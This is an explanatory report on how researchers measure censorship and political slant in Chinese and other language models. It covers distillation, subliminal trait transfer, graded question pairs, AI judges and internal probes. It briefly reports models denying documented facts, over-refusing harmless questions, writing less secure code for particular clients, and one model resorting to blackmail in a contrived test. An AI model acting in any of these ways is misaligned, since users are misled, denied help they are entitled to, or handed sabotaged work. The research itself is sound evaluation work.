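The comparison is cleaner for a distilled model whose starting model is public. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-70B by training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on outputs of the much larger R1. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find topics that each 70B model refused to discuss. DeepSeek-R1-70B refused requests about Taiwan, human rights, the Chinese political system and other China-sensitive subjects that Llama-3.3-70B would discuss, so the additional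 training must have caused the change.

R1-style models write out their reasoning between two markers before they answer, but DeepSeek-R1-70B left this space empty in 96% of its refusals. Llama-3.3-70B was not trained to reason between such markers, so DeepSeek-R1-70B must have learned the format from R1's outputs. DeepSeek has not published those outputs, but some of them probably contained refusals with empty reasoning.

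But the student didn't pick up all of R1's behaviour. DeepSeek-R1-70B makes far fewer false statements than R1 on censored subjects. One plausible reason is that distillation taught the student when to refuse but didn't replace much of what it had learned about China in Meta's pretraining.

*Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, a newer online report by Cyril Gorlla, founder of the AI company CTGT, tested whether censorship can spread through training examples that don't mention China. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. It wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four language models scored each answer from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with 96 human ratings.

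On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the Chinese and non-Chinese questions differed by 45.45 points. Every student's gap was within one point of that of the GPT-OSS model it started from, so no measurable censorship had transferred to the students.

### Why the starting weights matter

Gorlla's explanation draws on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In experiments that Anthropic published, a teacher model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This happened only when the teacher and student shared a base model.

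A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and fine-tuning then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount t. For a given prompt, let J record how much the output moves when each weight changes. The teacher's output has then shifted by about Jt. If the student takes one small training step to close that gap, its own weights change by:

s = ηJᵀ(Jt)

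Here η sets the size of the step. The dot product of the two weight changes shows whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction:

s·t = η‖Jt‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about, and it moves at least partly towards the teacher whenever the teacher's output has changed. Training on a prompt that asks for numbers can therefore move the student's weights towards a change that also affects the preferences the student expresses.

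Take a network with two weights and one output, where J = (3, 1) and t = (1, 2). The teacher's output has moved by 3 + 2 = 5, so the student's step is η(15, 5). Its dot product with t is 25η, which is positive. Suppose instead that the student comes from a different network, where J = (3, −2), and has to close the same gap of 5. Its step is η(15, −10), and the dot product is −5η. The student learns to match the teacher on this prompt, but its weights move slightly against the teacher's change. In separately trained networks, weights at the same position do different jobs, so there is no reason to expect the two changes to point the same way.

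*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a single vector to the activations accounts for most of the effect in two open models. This fits the calculation, since a vector that represents a preference for owls in one network would usually represent something else in another.

DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-OSS started from different weights, and the finance data contained no China-sensitive examples for the student to copy, so CTGT's result is what the theory predicts. But the training was also so small and narrow that it might not have passed on censorship even if both models had started from the same weights. It used 220 prompts and a few hundred example answers, according to a passage from CTGT's write-up that a reader quoted in the discussion. The method focused on points where the student made a reasoning mistake, and trained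 it on about the next 100 tokens of a corrected answer. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* also notes that CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish the mechanism.

CTGT plans to try a Chinese teacher model with a Chinese student model, and expects censorship to transfer more easily there. But the theory of subliminal learning gives no reason to expect more transfer between DeepSeek and Qwen than between DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, because the models in each pair start from different weights.

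### Censorship from answers about other subjects

Conmy's experiment also used a teacher and student from different families, but it gave the opposite result. The teacher was Qwen3.5-9B and the student was the base version of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Conmy trained the student on Qwen's answers to 20,000 prompts typical of general post-training. A classifier flagged only four of the 20,000 as China-sensitive. Conmy then asked the student 90 questions about subjects that China censors, and another model counted how many documented facts it denied. Qwen denied about 44% on the same measure.

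| Training given to Llama-3.2-3B | Documented facts denied |
| --- | --- |
| None | About 1% |
| Qwen's general answers, without the flagged ones | About 35% |
| Qwen's general answers plus its answers to 660 China-related prompts | 48% |
| Qwen's general answers plus Gemma's answers to the same 660 prompts | About 5% |

The 1% figure is a weak baseline, because a base model that doesn't properly answer questions can't deny much. The last row is more informative. In that version, Google's Gemma wrote only about 3% of the training examples, yet the student's denials nearly disappeared.

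Several differences could explain why censorship spread here and not in CTGT's test. Conmy used far more examples, on a much wider range of subjects, and a high learning rate. OpenAI had also trained GPT-OSS to behave as an assistant. A Llama base model has had no such post-training, so it may take on more of its teacher's character, including how it treats governments and disputed facts. Conmy considers true subliminal learning unlikely because the models have different origins. Early follow-up work suggests that the cause may be general political content in the 20,000 answers, which the China filter would have missed.

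Similar effects occur with traits unrelated to politics. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines a version of Google's Gemini that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. The model was sometimes confused about the date, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both traits came largely from the teacher, the model that had written the training answers. Dropping certain small sets of prompts didn't remove the traits, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did.

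Given these results, the maths transcripts used by Khursheed and colleagues could have passed on some tendency to refuse harmful requests, if an assistant model with that tendency wrote them. But only some of the base models often refused after training on them, so the base models must also have mattered.

### Attribution without the developer's data

Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders usually have to work from the finished weights. Each comparison between models can help identify the stage of training a behaviour came from.

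| Comparison | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base and chat versions of one model | Whether the behaviour appeared before the base model's release | Whether it came from web text or assistant transcripts |
| A student and the model it started from | Whether the added training changed the behaviour | Whether the training examples showed it openly |
| Different teachers answering the same prompts | Whether the source of the answers matters | Which feature of the answers carries the behaviour |
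| Extra pretraining on selected text | Whether such text can cause a slant | Whether it caused the slant in a released model |
| The same questions in two languages | Whether the slant depends on language | Which stage produced the difference |

None of these comparisons can show what a developer intended. Rager and colleagues say that without the training data, they can't tell whether a refusal they found came from deliberate training or from a model generalising too broadly. They were able to check their search method against Tulu 3, whose safety-training data is public, but DeepSeek offers no equivalent data.

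Researchers could also narrow down the source of Qwen's refusals by training Qwen3.5-9B-Base and a Llama base model on the same maths conversations, then asking both about Tiananmen and Xinjiang. The conversations should be human-written to rule out traits passed on from a teacher model. If only the Qwen model refused, its refusals must have come from training before the base model's release. If neither refused, Alibaba's later post-training would be the more likely source of the finished assistant's refusals, although the maths training might also have weakened an existing tendency to refuse.

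## How can questions and tasks reveal a slant that refusal counts miss?

Frank asked Qwen2.5-7B and two newer Qwen3.5 models the same 16 political questions in Chinese. The older model refused one and the newer models refused none, but the newer models' answers followed the Communist Party line more closely. To detect this slant, a tester has to grade the content of the answers and compare them with the same model's answers about other countries. The choice of questions, judge, language and sample size can each change the result considerably.

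### Questions in matched pairs

Frank's 32 matched pairs, such as the one on Tiananmen and Kent State, give a simple measure of political refusal. If a model refuses b of the China questions and c of the others, in n pairs, the gap in percentage points is:

gap = 100(b − c) / n

A model that refuses both questions in every pair has a gap of zero, and so does a model that answers everything.

Frank wrote four questions, ranging from neutral to provocative, on each of eight topics. Some Chinese models refused even a plain question about what happened at Tiananmen Square. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only hostile questions, such as those that called Xi Jinping a dictator. A test with only provocative questions would not have shown this difference.

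To check that the pairs were fair, Frank put all 64 questions to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, which answered every one neutrally. Frank also excluded three pairs because no Chinese model had censored only the China question. This exclusion is questionable because removing pairs that show no gap raises the average gap. Going from 32 pairs to 29 could inflate it by about a tenth.

Matched questions can also reveal a slant on subjects that nobody would expect a model to censor. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, asked Qwen3 about the international reputations of China, the United States, Kenya and Belgium. Qwen3 described China's reputation in entirely positive terms, although Pew Research Center polls show broadly negative views of China internationally. The researchers had also supplied the opening words of the model's reasoning, which led it to write out guidelines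 for its answer. The guidelines called for a positive answer about China and neutral answers about the other three countries. The opening words implied that such guidelines existed, so Qwen3 may have made some of them up. The difference between countries is better evidence, because the researchers changed only the country.

Refusals of harmless questions about sensitive places are worth counting separately. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* points out that a model can stay within China's 5% limit on refusing acceptable questions and still refuse too many harmless questions on topics related to sensitive ones. For example, a model could pass a test of 1,000 acceptable questions by answering 950 and refusing all 50 about food, music and travel in Xinjiang.

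### Grading the content of an answer

Frank used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade every answer that wasn't a refusal. A score of 1 meant a neutral, factual answer, and 5 meant pure Party talking points that denied established facts.

| Model | Released | Refused | Average slant score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 (6%) | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4.83 |
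| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

All four models scored about 1 on the matching Western questions, so they were capable of neutral answers about similar events.

The evidence for a trend in refusals is weaker than the evidence for the slant. Only four answers changed from a refusal to something else between Qwen3-8B and either Qwen3.5 model. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, all four would go the same way one time in eight. Gemini also labelled two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers as similar to refusals, because they were short stock replies. The larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B refused about a fifth of the questions Khursheed and colleagues asked it. So Frank's results don't establish that Alibaba's newer models have stopped refusing.

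Researchers can also check answers against known facts. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They recorded refusals, response length, and whether each response was "completely inaccurate", meaning that it left out the key parts of the correct answer.

One Chinese model, asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, disputed the question by replying that no official information identified him as an activist. Another answer, about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and praised the government for keeping the internet clean. A third described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

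The models ranked differently on refusals than on inaccurate answers. When Pan and Xu asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, far more than the other Chinese models, but it tied for the lowest rate of completely inaccurate answers among them, at about 8%. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and was completely inaccurate about 22% of the time. The non-Chinese models refused at most 2.8% of the time, and between 6% and 10% of their answers were completely inaccurate.

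Even this measure would miss many slanted answers. For instance, an answer about Gao Yu would count as correct if it stated that she was a journalist and that the authorities arrested her, even if it added that she deserved it. Answer length is a rough clue to omissions. Chinese models gave shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

A tester who combines refusals and slanted answers into one score also has to decide what a refusal is worth. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, reported tests by the benchmarking company Vals AI that scored answers from −1 (critical of China) to +1 (favourable). Readers can count refusals as 0, count them as +1 or leave them out. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions, gives 40 favourable answers and gives 20 critical ones:

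Refusals count as 0: (40 − 20) / 100 = 0.20

Refusals count as +1: (40 + 40 − 20) / 100 = 0.60

Refusals left out: (40 − 20) / 60 = 0.33

The model's behaviour is identical in all three cases. This affects real comparisons, because non-Chinese models refuse prompts too. In *Model Audit*, a follow-up to the state-media study by Waight and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. The original study sent refusals to the judge, where they usually lost to a proper answer. The follow-up left out any prompt that a model refused in either Chinese or English, so the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable.

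### How far can an AI judge replace a human?

Most of these studies use a language model as the judge, since people can't read tens of thousands of answers. Frank tested how well this works by asking a human and several language models to sort the same 96 answers into eight categories. The answers came from models that Frank had edited internally. Gemini chose the same category as the human for 54% of the answers, and Claude Haiku for 57%. A second human agreed with the first on 80%.

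Both AI judges agreed with the human much more often, on almost 90% of the answers, when the only choices were the broad categories "invented", "not invented" and "refused". The main disagreement was over political evasion, which Gemini found in 43 answers. The human agreed on only 14 of them and classified most of the other 29 as partly factual, generic or accurate. Someone relying on Gemini would have reported evasion in 45% of answers, compared with the human's 16%.

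Gemini also produced the slant scores for the Qwen models, and Frank did not check the maximum scores of 5.00 against human ratings. If Gemini mistakes incomplete answers for political ones, those scores may be too high. But it gave Western questions scores of about 1, and it gave GLM-4's Chinese answers an average of 1.08. Human reviewers in a separate part of the study also found Party framing in nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and in none of GLM-4's. So the large differences between models are probably real, but the difference between 4.83 and 5.00 is too small to interpret.

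An AI judge's reliability depends on the topic of the question. Frank's judges nearly always agreed about Tiananmen but often disagreed over answers about Uyghurs. Some language models refused to grade political answers. Testers should therefore have people grade a sample from every topic and language, including answers that the AI judge rated neutral. If people check only the answers it flagged as slanted, they will find its false alarms but not the slanted answers it missed.

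Readers of company results often can't make this check. Interpretic tested its edited Qwen model with Pan and Xu's questions. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* notes that Interpretic's model page does not name the judge or state whether anyone checked the grades.

### Changing the language and the setting

Testing in one language isn't enough. GLM-Z1 refused questions in Chinese that it had answered in English, and its remaining Chinese answers had an average slant score of 3.75. The Chinese set contained only accusatory and provocative questions, which could make any model look worse in Chinese. But that can't explain GLM-Z1's refusals, because it had answered the provocative questions in English.

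Ozerov similarly found that most of the current models tested gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The difference was much larger for Chinese models than for American ones. Answers in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, were also slightly more favourable than those in Traditional Chinese, which is common in Taiwan and Hong Kong. In an earlier test, described in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, the SpeechMap project found that Qwen3's censorship was strongest in Chinese and appeared only occasionally in Finnish.

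A model may be using the language to guess where the user is. To test this, Vals AI added an instruction that described the model as an internal tool at a company in a particular country. Chinese models generally gave less favourable answers about China when the company was in the United States. A derivative model could therefore look neutral in an American company's tests and behave differently for its customers in China.

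Forcing a model to answer yes or no also changed Vals AI's results, sometimes substantially. Under this constraint, models more often reasoned about which answer was expected. Short answers are easier to score, but they may not predict what a model writes when it can explain its answer.

Another weakness of agreement questions is that some models agree with almost anything. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) asks each question in two opposite forms and averages the scores, which cancels out automatic agreement but keeps a consistent political position. For example, a model that strongly agrees with both "Taiwan is part of China" and "Taiwan is not part of China" gets −2 for the first, pro-China statement and +2 for the second, for an average of zero. A model that strongly agrees with the first and strongly disagrees with the second gets −2 both times, so its average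 is −2.

### How many questions are enough?

Frank first screened 46 models with eight pairs of questions, then repeated the screen with 32 pairs. One changed answer moves the refusal gap by 12.5 percentage points with eight pairs and by about 3.1 points with 32. Moonshot's Kimi-K2 fell from +88 points (a difference of about seven refusals in eight pairs) to +9 (about three in 32), while Baidu's ERNIE rose from −50 to +74.

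Chance alone is a poor explanation for Kimi-K2's swing, though Frank attributes these swings to noise in a small sample. If the model refused about 9% of such questions, a random set of eight would produce seven refusals less than once in a million tries. The first eight questions may have been unrepresentative, or the model may have behaved differently in the two screens. Frank reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to outside hosts, so a change at a host could explain a difference in behaviour.

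For questions chosen at random, the usual margin of error for a refusal rate p is roughly:

margin = 2√(p(1 − p) / n)

At a refusal rate of 50%, the formula gives a margin of error of about 35 percentage points for eight questions, 18 for 32 questions and 8 for 145. The formula assumes that the questions represent the subject fairly, so it can't correct for a poor selection.

Repeating a question doesn't solve this problem either. Pan and Xu put each question to each model in 100 separate conversations, which gives precise refusal rates, but they still had only 145 questions. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* collected 19,712 responses, but they covered just seven topics, with 64 repetitions of each combination of model, topic, language and wording. If a model has an unusual position on Taiwan, asking again will measure that position more precisely but won't reveal its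 position on Xinjiang.

### Finding topics that nobody thought to test

Pan and Xu took their questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. These are good sources for known sensitive subjects, but a model may also avoid subjects that aren't on any list, especially if it has generalised too broadly from its training.

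One option is to ask about many subjects. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs* uses 250 questions generated from Wikipedia articles, on subjects including capital punishment and American police departments. Two non-Chinese models serve as controls. An AI judge records the strength and type of bias, distinguishing between refusals, lies and changes to key facts.

Rager and colleagues developed a more targeted search that works like a web crawler, which finds new pages by following links from pages it has already visited. The search starts with the phrase "a sensitive topic" and repeats three steps.

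First, the crawler supplies the start of a reply so that the model continues with a list of sensitive subjects. It keeps up to ten subjects from each list, translates any Chinese terms into English, and removes near-duplicates of earlier subjects. It then tests whether the model refuses to discuss each new subject. The model writes six requests for help related to the subject, then receives them as a user would send them. If the model refuses at least half of the time, the crawler adds the subject to the list of starting points for later rounds.

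The final step matters because a model can name a subject as forbidden and still discuss it. Rager and colleagues first tried a simple template that asked for the model's opinion on each subject. The template worked for subjects such as fraud, but it missed refusals that depended on the form of the request, for example when a question lacked essential information.

The crawler's coverage was measured on Tulu-3-8B, whose public training data covers 36 refusal topics. The paper's abstract reports that the crawler found 31 topics within 1,000 prompts, but the counts for individual categories add up to 30, which matches the reported recall of 0.83. Asking Tulu to list its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts. The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, where it found China-sensitive topics that direct questions did not reveal.

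The crawler searches only for refusals, so it would find little in a model that answers everything with propaganda. A tester could adapt it by changing the final step. For each new subject, the model would answer a question about China and a matching question about another country. The AI judge would score both answers for slant, and the crawler would keep the subject if the scores differed. The search would then depend on the judge, so people would need to check the subjects the crawler kept.

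### Current Chinese models differ widely

In Pan and Xu's tests, a model's country of origin had more effect on refusals than the language of the question. The gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general differences in ability can't fully explain it. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove regulation caused the refusals. Most of the models they tested date from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to models in use now.

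Ozerov's more recent tests, from October 2026, covered hundreds of questions. In a ranking of 25 models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.8 Max were the most pro-China and Grok 4.7 was the least. The groups overlap in the middle, where South Korea's Solar Pro 4 falls among the Chinese models and China's MiMo V2.6 Pro among the Western ones.

Some Chinese models criticise the government directly. When Vals AI asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and human rights groups. But the related GLM-5.3 ranked among the models more favourable to China, so testing one model in a family doesn't show how the others behave. DeepSeek's newest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely did and more often endorsed official positions.

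Vals AI counts any answer that describes the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective as pro-China, even if the description is accurate. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how much of their output is propaganda.

Ozerov also tested some derivatives of Qwen that other developers had trained to reduce the bias. These models' answers endorsed official positions less often, but some still showed the original slant.

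### Testing the work as well as the answers

A model can also express political assumptions in tasks that don't ask for an opinion. In Ozerov's tests, some models doing routine tasks used official Chinese wording that implied Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI's latest image model did too. But when Vals AI ran Chinese models as coding agents, the models' answers to political questions usually became less favourable to China. Testers can't assume that a model will behave the same way in other settings as it does in a chat.

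Decision models are easier to test because they output a number that needs no interpretation. Leybovich compared their ratings on 496 matched pairs of requests. Comparing ratings avoids the disagreements between judges described above, although someone still has to decide whether the two requests in each pair are equally acceptable.

Code is harder to evaluate. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) was the first prominent report of a political effect on code. The cybersecurity company gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and varied a phrase that described the client. Security flaws appeared in 19% of the code without such a phrase, and in 27.2% when the client was an industrial control system in Tibet. The distilled model DeepSeek-R1-70B often showed even stronger effects, so distillation may have passed them on.

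CrowdStrike used an AI judge, which identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy when checked against human scores for 85 answers. Sampling is a bigger concern, because each client phrase had 250 responses and the Tibet result therefore amounts to about 20 more flawed programs than expected. CrowdStrike tested 121 phrases or combinations of phrases, and about six of them would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance alone. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, raised the possibility that CrowdStrike had selected its most striking cases. But CrowdStrike found significant effects for Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, which it had reason to expect would matter.

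*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, tried to repeat the test and did not find the effect. But in one of its experiments, the judge rated about 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a political phrase, which left little room for an increase. CrowdStrike had not published every detail of its test, so the tasks or the judge's instructions may have differed. The failed attempt therefore weakens the case for the effect but does not rule it out.

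In a separate test, *What's in America's Code?*, the American consulting company Booz Allen compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for a US government client, with the largest increase, 130%, in Qwen3-Coder. Claude did not show the effect. However, because of refusals, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs. If a model refuses different tasks for different clients, the remaining programs are no longer matched across clients, so some of the difference could come from the tasks themselves.

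Hirundo's October 2026 study of Qwen3-Coder used a stricter measure of security. As Luria describes, the model repeatedly built a web service that stored private information, and only the client named in the instructions changed. Hirundo then ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public security benchmark. At least one attack succeeded against 70% of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. With 190 apps for each client, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 40 tests.

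Hirundo advertises the same result as a 19% increase, since 70/59 is about 1.19. That figure can't be compared directly with Booz Allen's 130%, because a 130% increase from 59% would mean that 136% of apps were vulnerable, which is impossible.

Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. Even if the client made no difference to any of them, the probability that at least one would pass the 5% threshold is:

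1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.43

The larger main run makes it less likely that the gap arose by chance, but it still covers the task where Hirundo most expected one. The company's three main results also use different comparisons. The first compares the US contractor with a Chinese contractor, and the second compares a Hong Kong democracy group with a neutral client. The third compares the US contractor with a neutral client, after adding instructions to write secure code.

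Hirundo acknowledges that its study can't show whether anyone deliberately built the effect into the model. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have given the model negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its work for them.

The type of organisation could also explain part of Hirundo's result. After Hirundo changed Qwen3-Coder to remove its political alignment, one significant gap remained between the US defence contractor and the neutral client, which Hirundo attributes to the type of organisation rather than its country. Testing American and Chinese football clubs alongside American and Chinese defence contractors would help separate the two effects.

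## What can measurements inside the model detect?

Measurements inside a model can detect that it recognises a politically sensitive subject, and they can find internal features that one model has and another lacks. They can't show on their own that the model censors anything, because models that answer openly about Tiananmen recognise the subject almost as reliably as models that give propaganda. To show that an internal signal affects behaviour, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answers change.

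Most of the evidence comes from linear probes and crosscoders. A linear probe tests for something the researcher chooses in advance, such as political sensitivity. A crosscoder compares two models, and the researcher doesn't have to specify what kind of difference to look for.

### How a linear probe works

Frank trained probes on 48 questions. Half were about subjects that are sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, and half were matching questions about other subjects. For each question, Frank recorded the residual stream at the last token in a given layer (4,096 numbers in Qwen3-8B). The 48 lists form a matrix X with 48 rows and 4,096 columns. A second list, y, holds the labels, with 1 for a sensitive question and 0 for a control. The probe itself is a list of 4,096 weights, w:

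w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

The ridge regression formula for w adds λI to XᵀX, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Frank set λ to 1. XᵀX has 4,096 rows and columns but contains information from only 48 questions, so it has no inverse. Adding λI makes the matrix invertible and also keeps the weights smaller. To classify a new activation h, the probe calculates h·w and checks whether the result is closer to 1 or 0.

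### Why 48 questions fit any labels

The probe has 4,096 adjustable weights and only 48 labels to match. Each question gives one equation, h·w = label, and 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns almost always have a solution. They can lack one only if one question's activation is an exact weighted sum of the others.

Two questions with three numbers per activation are enough to show how a probe can fit arbitrary labels. Suppose the activations are (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 1). The weights (1, 0, −2) give the first question a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. If the labels are swapped, the weights (2, −1, −2) give the required scores of 0 and 1. Because a probe can fit either labelling perfectly, its success is no evidence of what the two questions mean. With 48 questions, a probe on the model's full activations can fit essentially all of the roughly 281 trillion possible labellings.

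The λI term stops the probe from matching the labels exactly, but it makes little difference here. On the training questions, the probe's scores are:

ŷ = K(K + λI)⁻¹y, where K = XXᵀ

K is a 48 by 48 table of dot products between the questions' activations. The labels can be split into 48 independent patterns. The probe reproduces a fraction μ/(μ + λ) of each pattern, where μ measures how strongly the activations vary along it. If μ is 99 and λ is 1, the probe reproduces 99% of that pattern. Dot products over 4,096 entries are usually large, so a λ of 1 is too small to prevent a perfect fit.

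Frank's controls confirmed that a probe's perfect score on its training questions is no evidence that a model has a special representation of political content. The political probes scored 100% in all nine models, at every layer tested. But in Qwen3-8B, probes also scored 100% at telling food from technology, science from history, and geography from music. When Frank shuffled the political labels at random 200 times, the probes still scored 100% from the third layer onwards.

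### Testing a probe on unseen topics

A more informative test is whether the probe works on a topic missing from its training questions. Frank divided the political questions into six topics, trained a probe on five of them with their controls, and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for every topic. Average accuracy was 92% to 100% across eight models. In a related test using six mixed groups of questions, the probes scored 73% to 100% with real labels and about 50% with shuffled labels, the same as guessing.

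So the models represent something that the political topics have in common. The 92% to 100% range is somewhat inflated, though, because Frank chose the best layer for each model after seeing the results. When accuracy was averaged over a fixed band of middle and later layers, Qwen3-8B's fell only from 98% to 97%, but GLM-4-9B scored only 79% and Phi-4-mini 83%.

Each topic also had few test questions. Frank's list of topic sizes adds up to 24 questions, not 48, but the reported accuracies fit topics twice as large as listed. For example, 94% on Tiananmen would be 15 correct out of 16. If so, the test included only four questions about Hong Kong and four about COVID-19.

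It is also unclear whether the probes detected sensitivity or only the topic of Chinese politics, because the controls were about subjects unrelated to the Party. A better control set would include harmless questions about Chinese politics, such as how many provinces the country has. If the probes still separated those from questions about Tiananmen, that would be stronger evidence that the model represents sensitivity.

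### Recognising a topic without censoring it

Yi-1.5-9B almost never refuses political questions, yet Frank reports that probes detect political content in it with high accuracy. Frank gives no figure for Yi and left it out of the main results because of problems with the data. Published numbers for other models support the same conclusion. The table lists probe accuracy alongside slant scores for answers in Chinese, where 5 is the most slanted.

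| Model | Probe accuracy on unseen topics | Average slant score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 5.00 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 100% | 3.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 4.83 |
| Phi-4-mini | 98% | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 94% | 3.54 |
| GLM-4-9B | 92% | 1.08 |

Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-mini have the same probe accuracy but behave very differently. This is expected because a model that answers questions about Tiananmen accurately also has to tell them apart from questions about cooking. Finding that a derivative model still recognises censored topics is therefore almost no evidence about whether it still censors them.

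In a small trial on gender stereotypes, Frank found a direction that separated eight stereotyped prompts from eight neutral ones, but removing it had no effect on the model's behaviour. Some direction will nearly always separate two groups of eight prompts, so both results are what we would expect if this one played no part in the model's answers.

One internal measurement, the stability of the direction separating political from control prompts, did follow behaviour more closely. Frank repeatedly resampled both sets of prompts and recalculated the difference between their averages. In Qwen3-8B and both Qwen3.5 models, the new directions were nearly identical to the original, with cosines above 0.95 (in Qwen3-8B, from layer 12 onwards). In GLM-4-9B and Phi-4-mini, which slant their answers far less, the cosines ranged from 0.55 to 0.83. Frank suggests that training a model to censor produces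 a better-defined signal. That is plausible, but all three models with stable directions come from Alibaba, so something else about how Alibaba builds its models could be the cause.

### How many prompts does a direction need?

A direction computed from too few prompts can lead to the wrong conclusion. Frank measured the cosine between the directions for political censorship and for refusing harmful requests in each model, to test whether models use the same mechanism for both. In Yi-1.5-9B, the cosine was 0.83 with eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, which would mean the directions were nearly the same. With 120 pairs it fell to 0.06, which means they were almost perpendicular.

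Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so going from 8 to 120 pairs should cut it by a factor of √15, or about 3.9. But the small sample may not be the whole explanation. When Frank drew many random sets of eight pairs from the larger collection, the cosines for Yi mostly fell within a range 0.10 wide, so a value of 0.83 would be very unlikely if that range was centred near 0.06. Random error also tends to pull a cosine towards zero, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. The first eight pairs probably differed systematically from the rest. They covered only cybersecurity, violence and social engineering, while the larger set also included fraud, drugs, misinformation and 60 requests from a public safety benchmark.

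The result for GLM-4-9B depended heavily on the choice of prompts. In an early layer, the cosine between its political and safety directions was −0.11 with eight prompt pairs and 0.93 with 120. When Frank kept the larger safety set but calculated the political direction from a broader set of political questions, the cosine dropped to 0.16, with an error range that included zero. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons. The GLM result suggests that the prompts also need to cover a wide range of subjects.

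Directions can't be copied directly between unrelated models. Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B both represent each token with 4,096 numbers, but their political directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.004. Steering GLM with Qwen's direction didn't clearly change its refusals, which went from five in 48 to four. Each model develops its own coordinates during training, so comparing two models requires some way of translating between them.

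### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder learns such a translation by describing the activations of both models with one shared list of features. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). The equations below apply it to models A and B.

First, both models read the same text, which gives the activations a_A and a_B. An encoder combines the two into a single list of feature strengths, f:

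f = ReLU(W_A a_A + W_B a_B + b)

The crosscoder learns the values of W_A, W_B and b, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The list is much longer than the activations, often with more than 100,000 entries, but nearly all of them should be zero for any token. If training works, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as legal language or a request for song lyrics.

Two decoders then try to rebuild the original activations from f. Every feature i has one vector for each model:

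â_A = Σ fᵢ dᵢᴬ + c_A

â_B = Σ fᵢ dᵢᴮ + c_B

The vectors for the same feature can point in completely different directions, because each is written in its own model's coordinates. The encoder connects them by giving the feature the same strength in both models. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss:

loss = ‖a_A − â_A‖² + ‖a_B − â_B‖² + γ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The first two terms measure the crosscoder's error in reconstructing each model's activations. The third penalizes the use of features, and γ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the crosscoder could use thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to be interpretable.

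After training, a researcher compares the lengths of the two decoder vectors:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

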